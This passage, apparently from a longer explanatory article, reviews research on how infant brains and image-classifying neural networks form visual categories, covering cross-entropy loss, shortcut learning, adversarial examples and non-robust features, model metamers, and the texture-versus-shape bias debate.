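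Names can influence categories even before children talk much. In one experiment, 10-month-olds expected two objects to make the same sound if an adult had given them the same name, and different sounds if the names differed, whatever the objects looked like. The infants seem to have inferred from a shared name that the objects had some unseen property in common.

### Categories before words

Babies have some visual categories before they understand any names. For *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026), O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues scanned awake infants as they looked at pictures, using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The main results come from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. The researchers used three pictures from each of 12 categories and left out faces, for which people probably have specialised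 mechanisms.

The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for every pair of pictures. In the ventral visual cortex, which adults use to recognise things, the two-month-olds' patterns already reflected the categories, even after the researchers accounted for the pictures' size, elongation, colour and compactness. The patterns also separated animals from inanimate things. Their correlation with a perfect split was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Rubber ducks fell on the animal side at every age, so the split seems to depend more on how things look than on whether they are alive.

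*The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* (Yan, Tung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first categories appear later. The researchers recorded the brain responses of 45 infants aged 3 to 15 months with scalp electrodes. The infants saw about four grey pictures a second, and every fifth picture came from the same category. A brain that distinguished this category from the others should therefore show an extra response at one-fifth of the picture rate. The researchers found no reliable response to faces at 3–4 months. Responses to faces appeared at 4–6 months, and responses to limbs and corridors followed at 6–8 months.

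The two results may be compatible. O'Doherty and colleagues found that a region on the side of the brain developed much later than the ventral cortex, and Yan and colleagues looked for category responses at electrodes over the sides of the brain. Yan and colleagues also had only 14 to 17 infants in each age group, so they could have missed weak responses.

If the two-month result holds up, two months of looking, together with whatever organisation the brain has at birth, were apparently enough to form these first categories. Language can't be their origin, because two-month-olds don't know any words, and neither can handling things, because they can barely reach for them. O'Doherty and colleagues also found that a neural network arranged the pictures somewhat as the infants' brains did, which suggests that such categories can come from regularities in visual input. Language would then modify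 existing groupings by changing how much each property counts and shifting the boundaries between categories.

However, adults chose the 12 categories, partly because children learn the words for them early. The scans could show that infants' brains distinguish these categories, but they weren't designed to discover groupings that adults don't have. If an infant's brain responded to something like grey spirals, this analysis would miss it, much as Network Dissection would miss a unit that did the same in a network.

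### Why legs and not grey spirals

Legs matter to people because they hold a body up and move it. A child who sees a dog's legs start to run can predict where the dog will go, and anyone who sees a cracked table leg knows not to lean on the table. A dog's legs and a table's legs differ in material, colour and movement, but both are often long and thin and stand between a body and the floor. English strengthens the grouping by using the same word for both, while French usually uses *patte* for a dog's leg and *pied* ("foot") for a table's.

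People can see that a ram's horns, a snail's shell and a coil of wire are all grey spirals, and could sort pictures that way if a game required it, but they have no everyday reason to give that combination of colour and shape much weight. The horns can injure someone, the shell protects the snail, and the wire may carry a current. Knowing only that something is a grey spiral tells a person almost nothing about what will happen next or what to do with it. An image classifier weights properties by how much they help with its training task, and it never has to use or avoid the objects in the images.

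## What training rewards, and images only a network recognises

We can measure how much a property helps with a task. Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its loss, the number that sums up its errors. A pattern that helps predict the labels can lower the loss, whether or not a person would notice it.

### Cross-entropy loss

To turn its scores for the labels into probabilities, a classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The usual loss for one picture, known as cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct label. As *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains, it is the negative logarithm of that probability:

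loss = −log₂ p(correct label)

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If the network assigns a probability of 1 to "ram" for a picture of a ram, the loss is 0. At a probability of ½ the loss is 1 bit, and at ¼ it is 2 bits.

In an invented example, a training set has four equally common classes: ram, dog, horse and table. A network that did not use the pictures could do no better than give every label a probability of ¼, for an average loss of 2 bits. If the network can detect one feature, that feature alone can reduce the average loss by at most its mutual information with the label.

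Legs are visible in 80% of the pictures in every class. The four labels therefore remain equally likely whether or not a picture shows legs, so the presence of legs carries 0 bits of information about the class.

A grey spiral appears in 70% of ram pictures and 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 pictures, 250 show rams and 190 have a spiral, and 175 have both. The best probability for "ram" when there is a spiral is therefore 175/190, or 0.92. When there is no spiral, it is 75/810, or 0.09, and each of the other three labels gets 0.30.

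| Picture | Number in 1,000 | Probability of the correct label | Loss (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ram with a spiral | 175 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Ram without a spiral | 75 | 0.09 | 3.43 |
| Other class with a spiral | 15 | 0.03 | 5.25 |
| Other class without a spiral | 735 | 0.30 | 1.73 |

The average loss is now 1.62 bits, so the grey spiral carries about 0.38 bits.

Gradient descent never calculates this quantity, but it responds to the same statistics. Take a weight in the last layer that connects a feature to the score for one label. With natural logarithms, which most software uses, the slope of the loss for that weight is the average over the training pictures of

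(p − y) × a

Here a is the feature's activation, p is the probability that the network gives the label, and y is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. Gradient descent moves the weight opposite to the slope. If a is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the network starts by giving every label a probability of ¼, the slope for grey spirals and "ram" is 0.25 × 0.19 − 0.175, or about −0.13, so the weight rises. For legs and "ram", the slope is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.2, which is 0, so the weight does not change. The formula does not depend on whether people can see the feature or have a word for it.

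A feature can lower the loss only if the network can compute it, and it won't lower the loss much further if it merely repeats what other features supply. A feature that is useless alone can become useful in combination. If wooden legs appear in 80% of table pictures and 2% of the others, they carry 0.46 bits, more than the grey spiral does. A network could detect them by combining a general leg feature with a wood feature, or it could learn wooden legs directly and never represent legs in general. The loss is the same either way, so a network could end up with separate detectors for cat legs and table legs.

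### The same feature in another task

A feature's usefulness also depends on the labels. In a variant of the example, a car and a coil of wire replace the horse and the table. Legs are visible in 80% of ram and dog pictures and 2% of car and coil pictures. Grey spirals appear in 70% of ram and coil pictures and 2% of dog and car pictures. The same photographs can be given four labels or two, "living" and "not living".

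| Task | Legs (bits) | Grey spiral (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ram, dog, horse or table | 0 | 0.38 |
| Ram, dog, car or coil | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| The same pictures as in the row above, living or not | 0.54 | 0 |

In the last row, the grey spiral is useless for classification because it appears in 36% of the pictures of living things and 36% of the rest. The photographs are the same as in the row above, but the network no longer has to distinguish a ram from a dog. By the ugly duckling theorem, some properties must count for more than others. Here the labels determine which ones, as they did for Mehta and Bonner's networks.

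### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test pictures resembling the training pictures but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to tell the shapes apart by location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

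A person would expect the network to learn the shapes, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule. Counting white pixels would have worked too, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have used position as a shortcut, since it applies the same filters everywhere. A network's design, as well as its data, therefore affects which pattern it learns.

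Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that appeared on the scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so knowing the hospital was enough for fairly good predictions. In the terms of the worked example, the token carried information about the label even though it was unrelated to the patient's lungs.

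Shortcuts can be features that anyone can see, such as a metal token or the snow behind the wolves in Freiesleben's example. A feature that matches no human category is also not necessarily a shortcut. A unit that detects grey spirals would become one if the network had to label a breed of ram without horns, but it might keep working for horned rams anywhere in the world.

### Patterns that people cannot see

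Other predictive patterns are much harder to notice. Researchers came across them through adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a network mislabels them. To make one, researchers adjust the pixels as in feature visualisation, but they start from a photograph and aim for a wrong label. People usually can't see the changes.

Such small changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. Pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset measure 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. A feature might add up all of these numbers with weights of +1 or −1. On a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), raising every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every other number by the same amount increases the feature by about 31. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical change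 is only about 0.6.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the labels. Many researchers had regarded such examples as errors that better training would remove. For a task with two classes, let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let f(x) be the value of a feature for picture x, adjusted so that its average is 0. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above 0. It is robust if this average stays above 0 even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to every picture. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary pictures, but tiny changes can make it indicate the wrong label.

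They tested whether such features were enough to train a classifier:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class. In the random version of the experiment, the target is any class, chosen by chance. In the fixed version, it depends on the true class, so that, for example, every dog has "cat" as its target.
3. Make a small adversarial change so that the network classifies the picture as the target.
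4. Label the altered picture with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The changes in step 3 were tiny. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives the limit as 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Spread evenly over a picture, a change of that size alters each number by less than 0.01. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

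| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. (Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes.)

The fixed version is more informative, even though its scores are lower. Every picture labelled "cat" in that training set visibly shows a dog. A network that learned only what people can see would call dogs "cat" in the test and get almost everything wrong. The new network was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something about cats from the changes that turned dogs into "cats". If these changes exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them about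 ordinary photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

A related experiment tried to remove the non-robust features instead. The researchers used adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly label adversarial examples made against it, and then built a training set containing mainly the features that this network used. An ordinary network trained on the new set resisted adversarial changes far better than usual, although it had seen no adversarial examples in training. A network's vulnerability therefore depends partly on its training pictures.

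Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case mathematically, in which each of two classes is a cloud of points with a bell-shaped distribution. Pictures may vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A slight difference between the classes in a direction with little variation is good evidence about the label, even if two pictures that differ in this way are almost the same by pixel distance. The vulnerability comes from the mismatch between pixel distance and distance measured relative to the variation in each direction. Adversarial examples therefore depend partly on people, who chose the measure by which the change counts as small.

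*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) offers one possible reason why a network would rely on fragile patterns when visible ones are available. It analyses artificial data in which the robust features are sparse and the non-robust ones are dense, and proves that ordinary gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust ones. Real photographs may or may not have this structure.

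### Published objections

Visible features may have leaked into the altered pictures. A small change can make a dog slightly more like a cat in ways that would be visible if they were stronger, and a new network could learn from these traces. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. It scored 23.5% on ordinary pictures after training on the random version, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from leaked robust features. More elaborate robust features might account for more of it. After training on the fixed version, the classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the new network's accuracy in that case.

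Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures have no adversarial changes. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and kept only the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace argues that the labels pass on what the first network had learned, and that Ilyas and colleagues' result is a special case of this.

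Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that something passes from one network to the next, but say that it consists of useful features. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and the new network will learn that green suggests frogs, which is often true. This seems right, but a green background is easy to see, so Wallace's result still shows that success with wrong labels doesn't prove that the patterns are invisible. The conclusion that they are invisible depends on the fixed version, in which the visible content consistently points to the wrong class.

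Nakkiran objects that some adversarial examples really are bugs. He made examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same task. He then repeated the fixed version of the experiment with examples of each kind, shifting every label to the next class. The last column of the table shows how often the new network followed the visible content and gave an ordinary picture the shifted label.

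| Adversarial examples | Success in fooling another network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Moved-on label for ordinary pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard method | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the standard method, the new network followed the hidden patterns about as often as the visible ones. Nakkiran's examples apparently contained no hidden patterns to learn, so the network learned to label dogs as cats. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that the examples from which a new network learned no hidden patterns also failed to fool other networks, as their theory predicts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the original finding and keeps the distinction, calling examples that don't rely on non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

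In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how useful non-robust features are. They built training sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and used them to train networks in four ways. One way used labels. The other three were self-supervised, which means that the networks learned without labels, by filling in missing parts of a picture, removing noise, or matching altered copies of the same picture. The researchers divided each network's accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on ordinary pictures. On Tiny ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.65 with labels, but only 0.14 with noise removal and 0.07 with matching. Robust features scored between 0.78 and 0.88 with labels, noise removal and matching.

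Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They also found that adversarial examples usually fool networks of different designs trained in the same way, but seldom fool networks trained in a different way. The worked example suggests a milder conclusion, that these features do predict labels in ordinary photographs but are much narrower than a category such as "leg", which helps people with many tasks. A feature can carry a lot of information about one set of labels and none about another. For example, a faint pattern that distinguishes cats from dogs may be little help in predicting what belongs in a missing patch of an image.

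People may also be able to perceive some of what networks respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them. But adversarial images vary widely, and success with some kinds doesn't show that people could interpret changes as small as those in the relabelled pictures. In medical imaging, where people's intuitions about pictures are weaker, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that non-robust features are useful too, and describes them as noise-like patterns when isolated.

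### Model metamers

Adversarial examples show that a network can respond to differences that people miss. Model metamers test the reverse, whether a network ignores differences that are obvious to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural picture at a chosen layer. The term comes from colour research, where metamers are different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical.

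The toy layer with a grey-spiral unit and a fleece unit shows why such images must exist. The ram gave activations of 0.9 and 0.8. A photograph of a coil of wire on a sheepskin rug might give the same two numbers, so no later layer could distinguish the two images. Any layer that discards information has metamers, and a good classifier has to discard a lot, such as the lighting and the animal's position. If a network discards the same information that people do, its metamers for a ram should look like rams to people.

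Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers in the following way:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the activations at one layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust the pixels, as in feature visualisation, until the new image's activations at that layer nearly match the recorded ones.
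3. Keep the image only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of pictures and the network gives it the same label as the photograph.

If a network's responses to two images match at one layer, they also match at all later layers, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Earlier layers can still respond quite differently to the two images.

The researchers made metamers from five standard networks trained on ImageNet and five trained on larger collections, then asked people to choose one of 16 categories for each metamer. Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell with depth in all ten networks and was close to chance, about 6%, at the last layers, although the networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. MIT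 News' *Study* shows a photograph of a bear beside its metamer, which is colourful static. People's wrong answers for the late metamers followed no reliable pattern, so people don't seem to have consistently mistaken them for some other object.

Feather and colleagues ruled out several explanations. The activations matched closely, and metamers with better matches were no easier to recognise. Labels weren't responsible either, because four self-supervised networks gave similar results. Metamers from networks trained to rely less on texture were no more recognisable. Two networks that recognise spoken words had the same problem, and metamers from their late layers sounded like noise.

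The results also suggest that feature visualisation can make a unit look more human than it is. Researchers who create images for a unit often add a preference for smooth or natural-looking results. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smoothness, their metamers became easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. The network would have responded to the static in the same way, so a recognisable leg in a visualisation may come partly from the preference the researchers added.

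### Other networks and adversarial training

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks, which did little better than people at recognising them. Metamers from the late layers of a standard network were generally unrecognisable to other networks. The metamers that people recognised best also tended to be the ones other networks recognised best. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than a general difference between machines and people.

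Standard adversarial examples, by contrast, often fool several networks. A possible explanation for the difference is that networks trained on the same photographs and labels learn many of the same predictive patterns, but nothing in training determines how they should respond to static, which never appears in the photographs. Static optimised for one network would then resemble Nakkiran's bugs, which fooled only the network he made them for. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method optimised each image for several networks, switching between them every few steps, and could produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers. Metamers made for the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable.

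Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network that Feather and colleagues tried. Training with random changes of the same size had no such effect. Other networks also recognised the new metamers more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some peculiarities of individual networks. Metamers from late layers were still harder for people to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice probably overstates how well people recognised them, since someone can pick the right category from a badly distorted image.

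Resistance to adversarial examples doesn't seem to explain why some networks' metamers are easier to recognise. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers. The researchers also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes equally well. One smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The smoothing version's metamers were much easier to recognise. Feather told MIT News that the researchers don't really know why adversarial training helps.

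Separate evidence suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo made adversarial examples against adversarially trained networks. The changes were larger than usual, up to size 30, compared with a typical difference of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. They also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. Changing such a network's answer apparently requires altering things that also affect what people see.

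It is less certain how much we can learn from static about a network's normal behaviour. Many images can match a photograph's activations, and a search that starts from noise may find the strangest of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to search for images that a layer treats alike. For the late layers of a standard network, other networks recognised the resulting images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images differed more from the original photograph. So a late layer can group a photograph with recognisable pictures as well as with static. Feather and colleagues' main finding still holds, because a person would never put the static in the same category as the photograph, but metamers are a poor guide to the typical image that a network groups with a ram.

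People might have metamers that look like nonsense to everyone else. Nobody can check this the way they can for networks, because the procedure requires access to every activation and weight. Feather and colleagues doubt that all recognition systems have such peculiarities to the same degree, since fairly simple changes to a network reduced them. *MAME* (2025) proposes a way to explore metamers using feedback from human viewers, which could eventually allow a more direct comparison between people and networks.

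## Texture, local shape and global shape

Networks can also differ from people in how much they rely on features that both can detect. The longest-running debate about this difference concerns texture and shape. A ram's fleece is a texture, because people can recognise it from a small patch. The curve of the ram's horn is a local shape, meaning the form of a small part or a short stretch of contour. The ram's global shape is the arrangement of its head, body and legs.

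Children tend to extend the name of a new solid object to things of the same shape, as in the "dax" experiment. Many researchers used to think that convolutional networks also recognised objects by shape, combining their parts as InceptionV1's car detector seems to. But a network can contain units that respond to shape even if its answers depend little on them.

### Silhouettes and scrambled shapes

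In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and the deeper VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surfaces of other objects, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a ram with the coat of a bison. People could easily name the shapes. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 pictures, the texture for 4 and neither for the rest. For an aeroplane with an otter's fur, its top three labels were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook".

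Shape influenced VGG-19 more when the silhouette showed a manufactured object than when it showed an animal. The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to give texture less weight for manufactured objects because their textures vary more, as sofas can have any pattern but leopards all have similar fur.

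The researchers then tested both networks on pictures that didn't use another object's texture. Neither network's first choice was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 often labelled the drawings "envelope", probably because photographs of envelopes also show thin black lines on white. It did better on black silhouettes, with the right label among its top five for 20 out of 40, but this fell to 7 when the silhouettes were white on black.

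VGG-19 recognised half of the black silhouettes, so it must have used some information about form. Its errors suggest that it relied on local shape more than global shape. It labelled a bear drawn mostly with straight lines "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". These objects have straight edges, as the drawing did, but none is shaped like a bear.

Baker and colleagues tested whether the network relied on local shape by altering six silhouettes it had recognised, each in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other they kept the global shape and cut sawtooth edges all along the outline.

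| Silhouettes | VGG-19: right label in its top five | People: right name after a one-second look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% |
| Sawtooth outline | 0 of 6 | 92% |

(The 97% figure comes from other intact silhouettes in the same test.) Even with unlimited time, people named only 37% of the rearranged objects.

The reversal is striking, but the evidence comes from six objects, and only ten people saw each altered set. The sawtooth edges removed local shape, but they may also have added a texture that VGG-19 classified as fur, since it often labelled these pictures as poodles and other curly-coated dogs.

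### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran a much larger test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons, such as cat, elephant, bottle or clock. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture, and said that there was no right or wrong answer.

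The researchers gave the same images to four networks and counted how often each answer matched the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, whose curve detectors researchers have studied carefully. A network can apparently detect curves well and still classify an image by its surface pattern when that conflicts with the outline.

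The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, and there can be many of these. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested a ResNet-50 on images of this kind. It chose the shape for 11.7% of them and the texture for 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, which excludes the roughly 40% of images where the network's answer matched neither cue.

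Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn global shape. They tested a modified ResNet-50 whose units could each respond only to a patch of 9 by 9 pixels, which is too small to contain an animal's outline. Its top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the unmodified network. Tiny patches therefore carry a lot of information about the labels.

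They then built a training set in which patches would be much less useful, by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur might have the brushstrokes of a seascape. Texture no longer predicted the label, but the outlines mostly survived. On these stylised pictures, the 9-pixel network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on them raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. It also made the network more accurate on most kinds of distorted image, although blurring reduced its accuracy more than before.

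Baker and colleagues had suspected that convolutional networks would be unable to classify by global shape alone, even with training designed to teach it. The jump to 81% seems to count against this but doesn't disprove it, because the test doesn't separate global shape from the shape of individual parts. A cat with an elephant's skin still has the outline of a cat's ears, and a network could classify it by the ears without using the arrangement of the rest of the body. A version of the network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels scored 48.9% on the stylised pictures, so the full network must have used larger areas. But a 33-pixel patch is only about a seventh of the width of the picture, so the full network could still have relied on parts larger than a patch and smaller than an animal.

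### How cropping changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues showed that training can change networks' preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues looked for what causes that preference in ordinary training. They first checked that convolutional networks easily learn to classify by shape when the labels depend on it. One of their tests used large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

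One cause of networks' reliance on texture is random cropping, a routine step in preparing training images. Each time a photograph is used, the software usually cuts out a random rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the photograph, and resizes it to fill the frame. A crop from a picture of a ram might contain only fleece but would still be labeled "ram". The network can lower its loss on this crop by learning to recognize fleece, but it can't learn the arrangement of a ram's body from it.

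Hermann and colleagues trained four networks once with random crops of the photographs and once with a fixed crop from the centre, where the object usually is.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
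| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops increased the shape bias of every network, but all four still preferred texture, and all became less accurate. Shape bias can also differ more between two copies of the same design than it did with cropping. AlexNet's shape bias was 42.9% in the original experiment and 28.2% here, on very similar images.

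Other changes to the training pictures had a larger combined effect. Starting from the ResNet-50 with random crops, Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours of half the pictures, then added blur and noise, and the shape bias rose in steps from 19.5% to 36.1%. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%, the largest gain from a single change. Altering more of the pictures and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. These changes probably work by making surface detail less reliable for predicting the label, much as the paintings did. They also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.6% to 71.1%.

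The choice of training pictures may not be the whole explanation, because networks also seem to discard shape information they already have. Hermann and colleagues recovered more information about an object's shape from the later layers than the networks' answers reflected. A network that answers "elephant" for the cat with an elephant's skin may therefore still have represented the cat's outline.

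### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that images with conflicting cues are the wrong test. These images show which cue determines the network's answer, but a cue may do so because it is more conspicuous, even if the network would perform well without it.

Suppose a network scores each label by adding 3 if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches, and a label that matches neither never scores above 1. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" scores 5. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" scores 3 and "cat" scores 2, so the network answers "elephant". It follows texture in every such conflict, which gives it a shape bias of 0%. But if we smooth away the fur in the ordinary photograph, "cat" still scores 2 and wins, so the network can classify objects by shape alone even though its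 shape bias is 0%.

Burgert and colleagues also criticise the images. The textures weren't pure, because they included colour and pieces of contour. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues had often used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, and they explicitly counted a group of bottles as a texture. A network that labels such an image "bottle" may be recognising small bottle shapes. Style transfer also spread the texture over both the object and the background, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did.

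The icons that people clicked on in the experiment were silhouettes, which may have biased them toward shape, but this can't explain much of the difference. When Baker and colleagues had people write down what they saw, with no icons, participants still named almost all the sawtooth silhouettes.

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

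1. To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
2. To disrupt local shape as well, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
3. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
4. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from an alphabetical list of category names. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

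| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
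| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when the filter reduced texture, but only 28% when the researchers shuffled the small tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this may have been mistaken for a reliance on texture in the earlier experiment.

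Comparing the columns is risky, though, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Accuracy could fall further with the shuffle partly because it is the stronger alteration. The shuffle also creates new edges where tiles meet, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts could affect the networks.

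We can compare people with networks more safely because both saw the same pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost about 2% of their accuracy, while the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20%. So even by this test, an older network depends on texture far more than people do. It also depends far more on local shape.

### What remains of the texture claim

The evidence no longer supports the claim that a preference for texture is built into convolutional networks. Hermann and colleagues had already weakened that claim by changing the training pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that a modern training procedure raised the same ResNet-50 design from 28% to 62% on the small tiles, and that a newer convolutional network did about as well as the transformer ViT. Better training doesn't help every design equally, since MobileNetV3 and some others still depended heavily on local shape.

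The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on aerial and satellite photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, which is often a clue in skin lesions and stained tissue. The networks for aerial and satellite pictures depended more on texture, which makes sense when the labels include fields and residential areas. As in the invented example of the ram, the dog, the car and the coil of wire, a network relies on the features that help it predict the labels.

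The original finding about choices still holds if it is described more loosely. When an object's surface pattern conflicts with its outline, standard ImageNet networks tend to choose the category that matches the pattern, while people choose the one that matches the outline. Whether the pattern counts as texture or as many small shapes depends on how one defines texture and shape.

Kayyam (2026) disputes this revision in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, arguing that purely feed-forward convolutional networks remain fundamentally texture-biased because of their design and that more data won't fix this. If the claim is about the shape-bias score, it is hard to reconcile with the networks that reached 62% and 81% after their training pictures changed. It is more plausible as a claim about global shape, which neither that score nor the tests with shuffled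 photographs measure well.

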